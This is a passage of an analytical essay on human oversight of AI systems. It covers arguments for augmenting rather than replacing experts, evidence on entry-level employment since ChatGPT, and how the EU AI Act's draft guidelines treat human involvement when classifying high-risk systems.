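An organisation could meet most of the objections from Elish, Crootof and colleagues, Laux and Ruschemeier, and Wilson and colleagues by improving its oversight. It could give the overseer a stated purpose, real control and decent working conditions, and publish evidence of what the overseer achieves. Green agrees that some improvement is likely. For example, people seem to work better with an algorithm if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. But Green gives three reasons to doubt that training and design can solve the whole problem, and these are closer to objections to oversight itself.

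Bainbridge described checking a machine that does the job better than its human monitor as an "impossible task." Judging someone else's prediction is harder than making your own, especially if you can't see how they reached it. This is a strong argument against asking a recruiter to confirm two thousand scores one by one, but it is much weaker if the recruiter has information the program lacks. It doesn't apply to a reviewer who compares rejection rates by age and can stop the whole batch, though Green's definition of human oversight excludes that kind of review.

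Green also thinks that oversight policies contradict themselves, because they call for algorithms that follow rules consistently and for people who can make exceptions. The tension is real, but it is routine in legal systems, where most rules have exceptions. A policy could specify which circumstances justify an override. Green's criticism does show that when a policy merely calls for both consistency and flexibility, an overseer can't tell when to intervene, and nobody can measure whether she did it well.

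Green's last reason applies even to a perfect overseer. Suppose the overseer corrects every false match in a city's facial recognition system. Because the system then works very well, critics will find it harder to argue that the city shouldn't be tracking people at all. This is a reason to decide whether the city may use the system before asking who will check the matches. It isn't a reason to prefer bad oversight, since making the system itself more accurate would have the same effect.

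## The case for augmenting experts rather than replacing them

Most objections to human oversight concern a person who checks a machine's work, and they have less force when the person does the work herself with the machine's help. A radiologist who reads every scan isn't watching a display where nothing happens, and she gets the daily practice that Bainbridge's operators lost.

Three arguments support keeping experts at work in this way. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argues that professional work involves decisions that people ought to make. Economists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and David Autor argue that workers keep more pay and power when machines extend their abilities instead of imitating them. The safety argument is that an expert who still does the work is more likely to notice when the machine is wrong. Only the safety argument is a reason to expect augmentation to guard against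 errors, but companies and professional bodies tend not to distinguish the three.

### Pasquale's defence of the professions

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from a 2020 book, Pasquale offers four rules for the people who build robots, in place of the three that Isaac Asimov invented for robots in fiction. The first is that robots and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them". The others are that machines should not counterfeit humanity or intensify arms races, and must always show who created, controls and owns them.

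Radiology is a standard test case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *Humanizing Automation*, a review of Pasquale's book in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. Suppose a scan shows a slow-growing tumour in a woman of 88. Software may measure it better than any doctor. But whether to operate depends on what she wants from her remaining years and whether she trusts the person advising her, and someone has to be accountable for the advice. In Pasquale's view, judgments like these are part of a doctor's expertise.

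Pasquale also defends professions on political grounds, telling Commonweal that at their best they "distribute power over a sector to labor", so that owners and politicians don't run it alone. A hospital company can change a program's settings for every patient overnight, but it would have to persuade several hundred doctors to change how they practise.

Pasquale predicts that AI can make labour more valuable in almost every field, but warns against replacing people where the data and algorithms aren't good enough to do the job well. He therefore wants law, professional codes and insurance rules to steer technology. He thinks machines should take over dangerous or degrading work, with fair compensation and a route into other roles for the people who did it. Machines should assist people in jobs that are, or ought to be, fulfilling. For example, he is comfortable with robotic meatcutters but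 not with robotic day care.

The main strength of this argument is that a more accurate machine does not refute it. But it defends the doctor's role without defending every task within it, since a doctor could have that conversation with the 88-year-old without having looked at the scan. The warning about inadequate data and algorithms was more persuasive in 2020 than it is now.

### Bargaining power and new tasks

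Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) takes its title from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. He thinks that imitating people is the wrong goal for most AI. While a skill exists only in people's heads, an employer has to pay those people to use it, and they can refuse. Once a machine has the same skill, the machine's owner can do without them. If the machine instead lets people do something new that still requires their work, they can insist on a share of the proceeds.

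He predicts a trap in which imitation concentrates wealth and political power, and people who have lost their bargaining power struggle to win it back. He also expects augmentation to create more wealth overall. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine.

Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to automate. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work, and the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. He therefore wants tax and training policies that stop favouring machines over workers.

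Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the most developed recent economic case for augmentation in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, only one of which meets that definition without qualification.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
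|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a blood sample and a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already doing the job | Unclear |
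| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need new skills to install | Rises | Yes |

Suppose a new cable stripper lets electricians wire twice as many offices a day, but competition cuts the price per office by 60 percent. Their daily revenue falls by a fifth. In the same way, an employer can truthfully say that AI helps its staff do their jobs, even if their pay falls.

Acemoglu and his co-authors put their hopes in new tasks because earlier waves of automation were followed by new kinds of work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work does not always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

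There is much less evidence about AI itself. Schneider Electric has built an assistant that suggests repairs to electricians and drafts maintenance reports for engineers, who correct its recommendations and reportedly finish the reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on its effect on wages and concede that it could increase competition from less experienced staff. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. The historical evidence also comes from technologies that could not learn the new tasks they created, whereas AI might be able to learn them.

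They think companies underinvest in pro-worker tools because automation looks more profitable and because the AI field's highest goal is to build machines that surpass all human abilities. They consider nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, changes to tax and antitrust policy, and intellectual property rights that protect workers' expertise. Another is looser professional licensing, which would weaken an institution that Pasquale wants to protect.

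### Experts who can tell when the machine is wrong

Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why an unreliable AI can still be useful to an expert. A machine that works alone has to be nearly flawless, since nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that froze during a bypass operation. A tool like a stethoscope can be less reliable because the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

One example compares two hypothetical AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The first directs an untrained worker through each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic. The example was meant to explain wages, but it applies at least as well to safety. If the AI misidentifies the faulty part, the mechanic may notice that the part doesn't explain the symptoms, while the untrained worker lacks the knowledge to check the instruction.

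Doing the work also keeps that knowledge fresh. So people who regularly perform a task should catch more of an AI's errors than people who only approve its outputs, and should catch fewer as they do less of the task themselves. Experiments on experts' performance and skills can test these predictions. The natural policy is Bainbridge's remedy of regular hands-on work and simulator practice.

The comparison to a stethoscope is slightly too favorable to AI, because a stethoscope never proposes a diagnosis. A doctor has to interpret what she hears through a stethoscope, but she can accept an AI tool's diagnosis without working it out herself. How much she still uses her own knowledge depends on how much of the interpretation the tool leaves to her.

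The safety argument can also conflict with the economic one. A tool that lets a junior mechanic do a senior mechanic's repairs may raise the junior's pay and shorten delays. It also gives the harder repairs to someone who knows less about what could go wrong. This could still be better than no repair at all, but it isn't a reason to expect people to notice more errors.

### How doctors and Google use the claim

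The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, expands "AI" as "augmented intelligence" to emphasise a design that "enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it" (*Augmented intelligence in medicine*). Robeznieks writes in *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component* that the AMA chose the term deliberately. But the term covers the whole field, including any program that rejects insurance claims without involving a doctor, so it can't show that a particular product augments experts.

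In its first AI policy, in 2018, the AMA went further and said that a clinician combined with AI could outperform either alone. This claim of complementarity needs a kind of evidence that Pasquale's argument doesn't. Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024) reports that the American College of Physicians also wants AI to enhance human intelligence, not replace it.

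The AMA's more recent policies are more specific. In June 2026 its delegates resolved that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA opposes using AI as a substitute for a doctor's review when insurers decide what to cover, and wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, lists further demands. Autonomous tools should work at the direction of the treating physician and have auditable data on their safety and efficacy. Doctors should get enough information, such as how strong the underlying medical evidence is, to make sound decisions when they use a tool's advice. In November the association added a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

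The AMA took a position closer to Pasquale's in a framework from August 2026. It accepts that doctors' individual tasks will change but not their responsibilities, which it names as human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, defended this view in an interview with Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. In response to the claim that AI now rivals doctors at diagnosis, Whyte questioned whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. That answer protects the profession but weakens the safety argument. If doctors can hand over diagnosis, they will get less of the practice that would help them notice a wrong diagnosis.

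Doctors gain from a rule that medicine needs doctors, and companies that sell AI to professionals gain from reassuring their customers. In August 2026, Google released Gemini Enterprise for Legal, which helps lawyers with briefs, contracts and checking citations. The next month its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, called AI "a complement, not a replacement" for lawyers in an interview (Fried, 2026, *Google's general counsel says AI can't replace human judgment*). She said that legal practice depends on good judgment and that AI cannot be the final decision-maker. Her own department already uses AI to mark up contracts and prepare for litigation, so she was also describing how she works.

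Her statement combines the two assurances, much as Workday's does, but a lawyer could make the final decision on a brief without having helped write it.

Junior lawyers have traditionally learned through research, document review and drafting, which AI can now do. DeLaine Prado is not very worried about this, and compares it to the move from law libraries to the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a database finds cases for a junior lawyer to read, while the new tools can also read them and write the argument.

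### When augmentation protects anyone

Augmentation works as a safeguard only if the expert forms an independent judgment, has time to do so, and can act on it.

An expert can catch more of an AI tool's errors when her judgment is independent of it. Suppose a tool and a radiologist, each working alone, miss 10 percent of the bleeds on head scans. If she reads every scan in full and her misses are unrelated to the tool's, both will miss only about 1 percent. If she looks only where the tool has put a mark, the two together will miss at least 10 percent, because she can't catch the bleeds it missed. Real results should usually fall in between, because faint bleeds are hard for both people and software to detect. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, so she needs to be able to dismiss some of the tool's marks correctly.

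A radiologist can protect her independence by reading the scan before she sees the AI tool's marks. The order matters less if she has information the tool lacks, such as the patient's history. A lawyer might decide on the main argument before asking the AI for a draft. Both experts need a view of their own that the AI's answer could contradict.

Forming that view takes about as long as it did before the AI was introduced, which is a problem for anyone who bought the AI to save time. The recruiter with two thousand applications would need 200 hours, or about five working weeks, to read them all at six minutes each. Her employer is unlikely to pay for both those hours and the ranking program. She could realistically judge a random hundred applications before seeing their ranks, which would take ten hours and might reveal a pattern of bad rankings.

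DeLaine Prado says that lawyers can now get information "in minutes, not days", which gives them more time to think. But the firm decides how they use that time. It might let a lawyer spend a saved afternoon on strategy, or it might give her three more cases. The American Bar Association lets lawyers bill for the time they spend using AI and reviewing its output, though not for the time it saves, so firms can at least charge for careful review.

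Experts need protection from the consequences of disagreeing with a tool if they are to have the power to act. Some American doctors risk prosecution for overriding an opioid score, even though they might have sound judgment and enough time to exercise it. The AMA's demand that autonomous tools work at the treating physician's direction would give doctors formal authority over the tools. Doctors would also need to know that a reasonable decision to depart from a tool's advice won't count against them if it turns out badly.

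## The case that augmentation is not a safeguard

An expert who works with AI needs time and independence to catch its mistakes, and calling the product an assistant gives her neither. Some critics therefore see augmentation as a statement of intent that binds nobody. Others fear that the professions will make it binding, and that people whom a machine could serve well will have to pay for a human too, or go without.

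### From assisting to deciding

Suppose an insurer buys a program that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it. On Monday, a claims handler has 24 claims and can spend 20 minutes on each. She needs ten minutes to read a file properly, so she has time to form her own view and compare it with the recommendation. By Friday, her manager has raised her load to 160 claims a day, which leaves three minutes for each. Even if she spent all eight hours reading, she could read only 48 files properly and would have to accept at least 112 recommendations without checking them.

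The insurer uses the same software on both days, and the seller can use the same brochure. A real employer would probably take months to get from 24 claims to 160, and might never consciously decide to. Colleagues may leave and not be replaced, or a new target may require everyone to work as fast as the quickest handler. By Baum and Laux's test, the handler is still in the loop on Friday, because no claim goes through until she clicks. But the program now does most of the assessing she did on Monday, so it has replaced her on most claims.

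This is close to the charge of humanwashing, and AI executives accuse each other of something similar. In November 2026, leaders at Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed handing society's decisions over to AI, an idea that Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributed to some staff at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied favouring any surrender of human free will and accused rivals of using phrases such as "AI should be just a tool" without substantially changing what they build.

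### Helping with a task and cutting the job

A tool that augments workers at a task can still replace some of them in their jobs. Suppose ten tax preparers each complete 10 returns a week, and a new AI tool lets each complete 20. If customers still want 100 returns a week, the firm needs only five of the ten preparers.

Whether this happens depends on demand. The number of preparers the firm needs is its number of returns divided by the number each preparer can complete. If wages are its only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price halves.

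| Customers' response to half the price | Returns a week | Preparers needed |
|---|---|---|
| They buy no more than before | 100 | 5 |
| They buy 40 percent more | 140 | 7 |
| They buy twice as many | 200 | 10 |
| They buy three times as many | 300 | 15 |

In economists' terms, the ten jobs survive if the price elasticity of demand is at least 1, meaning customers spend at least as much in total after the price falls. Demand for tax preparation probably falls short of this, because people don't file twice as many returns when the price drops, although some who used to do their own might start paying for help.

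Most firms also have costs other than wages. If AI doubled each worker's output and wages were half the firm's costs, the price would fall by only a quarter, yet customers would have to buy twice as much for all the staff to keep their jobs. If the firm kept the saving as profit, customers would have no reason to buy more. But jobs are much safer where people are already waiting for the service. A public hospital with a long waiting list could treat twice as many patients with the same staff, without changing any price.

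In every row of the table, a preparer working a 40-hour week has two hours for each return instead of four. This is fine if the tool has taken over two hours of typing, but worse if the preparer used some of that time to notice when a customer's figures didn't make sense.

AI can reduce demand for junior staff even when it helps them more than it helps anyone else. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) presents a model in which AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do, and speeds juniors up on the rest. If the firm needs all its tasks done in roughly fixed proportions, both changes reduce the number of juniors it needs. The only offsetting effect in the model is that faster juniors can take over some of the seniors' work, and the job advertisements in the study showed little sign of this.

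### Entry-level hiring since ChatGPT

An employer can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners, so economists have looked for effects of AI among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

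More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. The firms had hired fewer young people but had not lost more of those they already employed.

The same economists used data from Anthropic that classify requests to its model, Claude, by whether they substitute for a worker or complement one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where more of the requests substituted for workers. Complementary use was associated with flat or rising employment, especially for older workers, though this pattern was less clear in newer usage data. Defenders of augmentation can fairly cite this as evidence that their distinction is real. But people used the same model in both ways, so nobody could have predicted from the seller's description which occupations would hire fewer beginners.

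Other American sources also show weaker entry into exposed work. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a household survey and finds the decline in office support and customer service, rather than in the technical occupations where AI had advanced most.

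However, young people don't seem to be ending up unemployed in unusual numbers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Some young people who can't get into occupations exposed to AI may be taking other work.

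#### The dispute over cause

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates for the decline in job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. They are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument about timing is serious. The advertisements peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates sharply and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline in software engineering and customer service, two of the best-known examples, had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot.

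They also point out that a hiring freeze affects a narrow age band far more than a wide one. If a firm with equal numbers of staff at every age hires nobody and dismisses nobody for a year, it will have a quarter fewer 22- to 25-year-olds, because the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have joined. Older age bands don't shrink in this way because younger staff age into them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate hardly changed. The gap also kept widening, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Their sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture what happened to office work. The Census Bureau paper estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young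 people's employment.

Education is a harder problem for the payroll study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean AI is best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

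Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. Two studies look at employers that had adopted AI, and they disagree. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. Within six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that some firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon, so part of the fall could reverse if those firms were too optimistic.

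In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official employment records. They found a similar decline among early-career workers, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives reported entirely new tasks, including checking AI output, the sort of change Acemoglu and colleagues hope for. But the Danish records end in December 2024, and encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work.

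Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others, and found a relative fall of about 16 percent for young workers in exposed industries by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI existed. In those recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. Meng and Chen conclude that their data can't attribute the recent decline to AI.

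The decline is fairly well established. AI is probably part of the explanation by now, because the gap has kept widening for so long, but nobody has shown how large a part. Whatever the cause, the decline matters to anyone who relies on experts to check AI, because people who never get a first job in a field don't become experts in it.

### When people are better off without the professional

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, argue in their 2015 book, *The Future of the Professions*, that machines are taking on more and more of what only professionals could once do. In a preface to the paperback, they added that clients care more about a reliable outcome than about a relationship with their lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *Clients are drawn to the advice more than the adviser, says Susskind*.

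In the British Academy's *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, Richard Susskind argues that people want the results professionals deliver rather than the professionals themselves. Patients want peace of mind rather than psychotherapists, he writes, and people in a legal dispute want a fair and final resolution rather than a court. Fifty million Americans were already filing their taxes with online tools, and few seemed to miss talking to a tax adviser. He expects people to switch to a machine if it can reliably produce the result more cheaply, quickly or conveniently. Many professionals reply that clients will always need a trusted, empathetic adviser, but Susskind thinks they are confusing the way they work with what they deliver.

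On this view, augmentation has the wrong goal. It aims to help a tax adviser, for example, when the customer may only want a correct return. Keeping the adviser is worthwhile if it makes the return more accurate, but otherwise the customer is paying only to benefit the adviser.

The argument works only if clients, or someone acting for them, can tell whether the outcome is good. A taxpayer may find out about a mistake when the tax authority writes to her. A man whose will is badly drafted never finds out, because the problem appears after his death. Professionals are licensed partly because clients often can't judge the quality of what they buy, and replacing the professional with a machine doesn't solve this. Somebody would have to test the machine's results instead.

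Susskind also accepts a moral limit on automation. In the ABA Journal's *The New Normal*, he called for public debate about which work to reserve for people even if machines do it better. His examples were switching off life support and passing life sentences. This brings him closer to Pasquale than their general positions suggest, although Pasquale would reserve much more.

#### When the alternative is no adviser

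Comparing an AI adviser with a good lawyer makes sense only for people who can get a lawyer. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction and 20 of them can get a lawyer. In this invented example, a lawyer handles 95 percent of cases correctly, an AI adviser 80 percent, and a tenant alone 40 percent. If only lawyers may advise, 19 of the 20 represented tenants and 32 of the other 80 get their cases right, 51 in all. If those 80 can use the AI, the total rises to 83.

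A rule that a lawyer must supervise every piece of AI advice would protect tenants from the AI's mistakes, but most tenants would again have no advice unless lawyers could check it very cheaply. This access-to-justice argument is probably the best reason not to insist on augmentation everywhere, and it applies equally to patients who can't get an appointment.

The result depends on how well people would manage alone. If the AI confidently gave tenants the wrong deadline, and they would otherwise have asked at the court office, it could leave them worse off than having no adviser. The AI could also reduce the other help available if a government cited it as a reason to cut legal aid. If all 100 tenants then used the AI and 80 got their cases right, that would still be far better than 51, but the tenants who lost their lawyers would be worse off. The AI's advantage over no help is a good reason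 to offer it to people who have none, but a poor reason to cut legal aid.

Some customers also want a person even when they could do without one. A Law Gazette contributor from Lawpath, an online legal company, says the company found little interest in a legal service with no human involvement and succeeded by combining software with lawyers' advice. Lawpath makes its money from that combination, and its customers can afford to pay, so its experience is weak evidence about the tenants.

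### Promises specific enough to check

Defenders of augmentation can argue that a company can make a binding promise, even though the word "augmentation" alone binds nobody. The insurer could promise not to refuse a claim until a named handler has read the file and recorded a view, and to let no handler decide more than 40 claims a day. Giving a handler 160 claims a day would break this promise, and the insurer's own records would show it. A business customer could write the same terms into a contract and ask for the logs. A regulator could treat a false public statement about who decides claims as misleading.

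A specific promise also makes gradual change easier to notice. The manager who wants to raise the limit from 40 to 60 has to ask someone to change it, and that person can ask how many wrong recommendations the handlers caught at the old limit.

The promise has to come from the insurer, because the seller of the program doesn't set the handlers' workload. People whose claims are refused usually can't enforce a contract between the insurer and a business customer, and may never see it. Competition can also work against the promise, since an insurer that lets each handler decide 160 claims a day has lower costs than one that limits each handler to 40.

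The Susskinds' argument suggests that promises about results could serve as a safeguard. A service that advises tenants without a lawyer's involvement could publish its error rate on deadlines, as measured by outside tests, and compensate tenants when it gets one wrong. That would probably protect a tenant more than learning that a lawyer had supervised the software in some unspecified way.

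## Whether calling a system an assistant changes its legal duties

A company may call its product an assistant to reassure customers, but it may also hope to avoid the legal duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to make human oversight possible. Under the EU AI Act, the description has very little effect by itself. The duties depend on the task the provider intends the system to do and how far the output could shape a decision about someone. American law on clinical software and Italian law on the professions give more weight to what the human does.

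The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of the EU rule. It came out on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, so details may still change. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats them as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities should also follow.

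### Why adding a human doesn't change the category

A provider must first determine whether its system's intended purpose is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission says human involvement "has no effect on the classification" at this step. A recruiter who checks a ranking of job applicants doesn't change what the ranking is for. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so letting a provider leave the category by promising oversight would be circular.

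If the provider then argues that the Article 6(3) exemption applies, human involvement can matter, but only as evidence of what the system does. Suppose a recruiter reads and scores every application herself, and a program then checks that she added up the scores correctly. This order helps show that the program only refines her work. If the program ranks the applicants and she approves the ranking, her approval does not help show that. The Commission expressly rules out an exemption for a provider that merely adds a requirement for human involvement.

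Disclaimers also have little effect, because a system's intended purpose depends partly on its marketing. The European Commission explains in the draft's section on general principles that a provider can't rely on a line in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A company that sells "an assistant for everything your personnel department does" could therefore take on more duties than one that sells a tool for reformatting CVs.

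Customers can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. If an employer buys a general chatbot for writing emails and then sets it up to rank job applicants, the employer may legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

### The four conditions of the exemption

A provider can exempt a listed system if it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task. The Commission wants authorities to interpret all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

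- **(a) A narrow procedural task.** A school admissions program may sort applications by the grade applied for, and a visa program may convert scans to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. Neither may score or rank what it sorts, or label a document "useful" or "less useful".
- **(b) Improving the result of finished human work.** The person must have completed the activity and reached a result before the system starts. The system may clarify or verify that result but not replace it with a substantially different one.
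- **(c) Detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them.** A program might notice that a teacher has marked one class more harshly than her usual pattern would suggest. It may not replace or influence her marks without "proper human review".
- **(d) Preparing for an assessment.** A program may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance. It may not recommend whether to grant the benefit.

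Only condition (c) makes human review part of the test. The Commission expects the reviewer to consider the elements of the original assessment alongside the system's finding, and expects the system to give information about each discrepancy instead of just flagging it. In return, the system may play a more substantive role than under the other conditions, because the review it prompts can change the decision.

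The line between preparation and recommendation will probably cause the most argument. The Commission draws it according to how close the task is to the final decision and whether the output is general information or an evaluation of the particular case. If insurance claims were a listed use, a tool that found the relevant policy clause for the insurer in the earlier example might count as preparatory, but one that recommended refusing the claim would not, however much time the handler had to disagree.

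In the draft, the Commission says that a system meeting one of the conditions for exemption needs no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous. But it also says that authorities must read those conditions in light of the Act's general idea that an exempt system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. In practice, a provider will therefore still have to consider whether its system has that influence.

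### Profiling and systems in several parts

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's health, reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgment or prediction. A customs program that assesses a shipment's risk from its container number and route doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods.

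This exclusion is broader than it may look. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from its usual pattern. This use could meet condition (c), but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. That is profiling, so the provider loses the exemption.

The program that ranks two thousand applicants doesn't qualify for the exemption, because evaluating how suitable people are for a job is profiling and because the Commission doesn't accept ranking as a narrow procedural task. Both reasons apply even if the provider says the program supports the recruiter's judgment. Many of the listed uses consist of evaluating people, so the exemption will mostly apply to tools that handle documents.

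A provider might divide a recruitment product into modules to avoid the duties for high-risk systems. One module could extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third put the closest matches at the top of the recruiter's screen. The European Commission would assess the three together because their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, even if the provider called the extraction module preparatory and the display module procedural. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that carry out linked actions. A module can stay exempt if it is separable and its outputs don't feed into anything that materially influences the examination of an individual case. The extraction module would have a better chance of exemption if the provider sold it as a separate product for archiving old applications.

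### Who checks a claim to be exempt

The provider makes the assessment itself. It must record which condition applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone, before it sells the system or puts it into service. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the record at any time. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can demand corrections and impose fines.

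Once a provider claims the exemption, the high-risk duties of both provider and deployer no longer apply, including the duty to assign a competent person to oversee the system. Article 14 has no lighter version for exempt tools. A provider that wrongly calls its recommendations preparatory may therefore leave thousands of decisions without any required oversight until somebody complains or an inspector reads the database entry. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy, which takes little effort, but a deployer has an incentive to believe a claimed exemption because it also frees the deployer from its high-risk duties.

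### From proofreading a judgment to drafting one

In the courts, an AI system can be high-risk without deciding anything, because Annex III lists systems for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to assist it in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts. A company that advertises an assistant to help judges interpret the law is describing a use that closely matches this wording.

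Under Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory introduction, AI tools can support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The Act still regulates these supporting tools, because a judge can make the final decision and yet adopt a biased analysis. A seller could read the recital as approval for any tool that leaves the final decision to the judge, but a recital can't create an exemption that the Act's articles don't contain.

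The draft and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* web page give the same court examples, ranging from those with almost no influence on a judgment to those with a great deal.

A proofreading tool that corrects the style of a finished judgment without changing its content is exempt because it improves completed human work. The Commission doubts that such a tool counts as assistance in the legal sense.

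**Checking for omissions.** Another exempt tool compares a judge's draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft doesn't address. It is not allowed to assess whether a witness is credible or suggest how to answer a question. Suppose a judge has drafted a ruling against a tenant, and the tool points out that the draft doesn't address a receipt for the March rent. The judge looks at the receipt, believes it, and rules for the tenant instead.

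The tool had considerable influence in that case. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that an improvement should not change anyone's legal position, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the change is attributed to the judge rather than the tool. That seems a fair reading, because she had already formed her own view and the tool raised a question without answering it. But the tool can also fail to flag the receipt, and a judge who takes that as confirmation may check less carefully than before. Because the tool is exempt, the Act's high-risk rules do not require its provider to find out how often this happens.

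The Commission treats legal search tools inconsistently. In one example, a tool that searches by keyword or by general area of law is a search engine and falls outside the listed use. In another, a case-law database with keyword search, natural-language search and summaries falls within the listed use but is exempt as a narrow procedural task. The difference matters because a provider has to document and register an exempt system, but not one outside the listed use.

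The summaries are harder to defend as procedural, because summarising a forty-page judgment means deciding which parts of its reasoning matter. The Commission seems to recognise this in another paragraph, which says that a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk. It does not class a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence as high-risk, on the assumption that the tool draws no conclusions. But if two witnesses give different times for the same telephone call, a tool that enters only one of the times has arguably drawn a conclusion.

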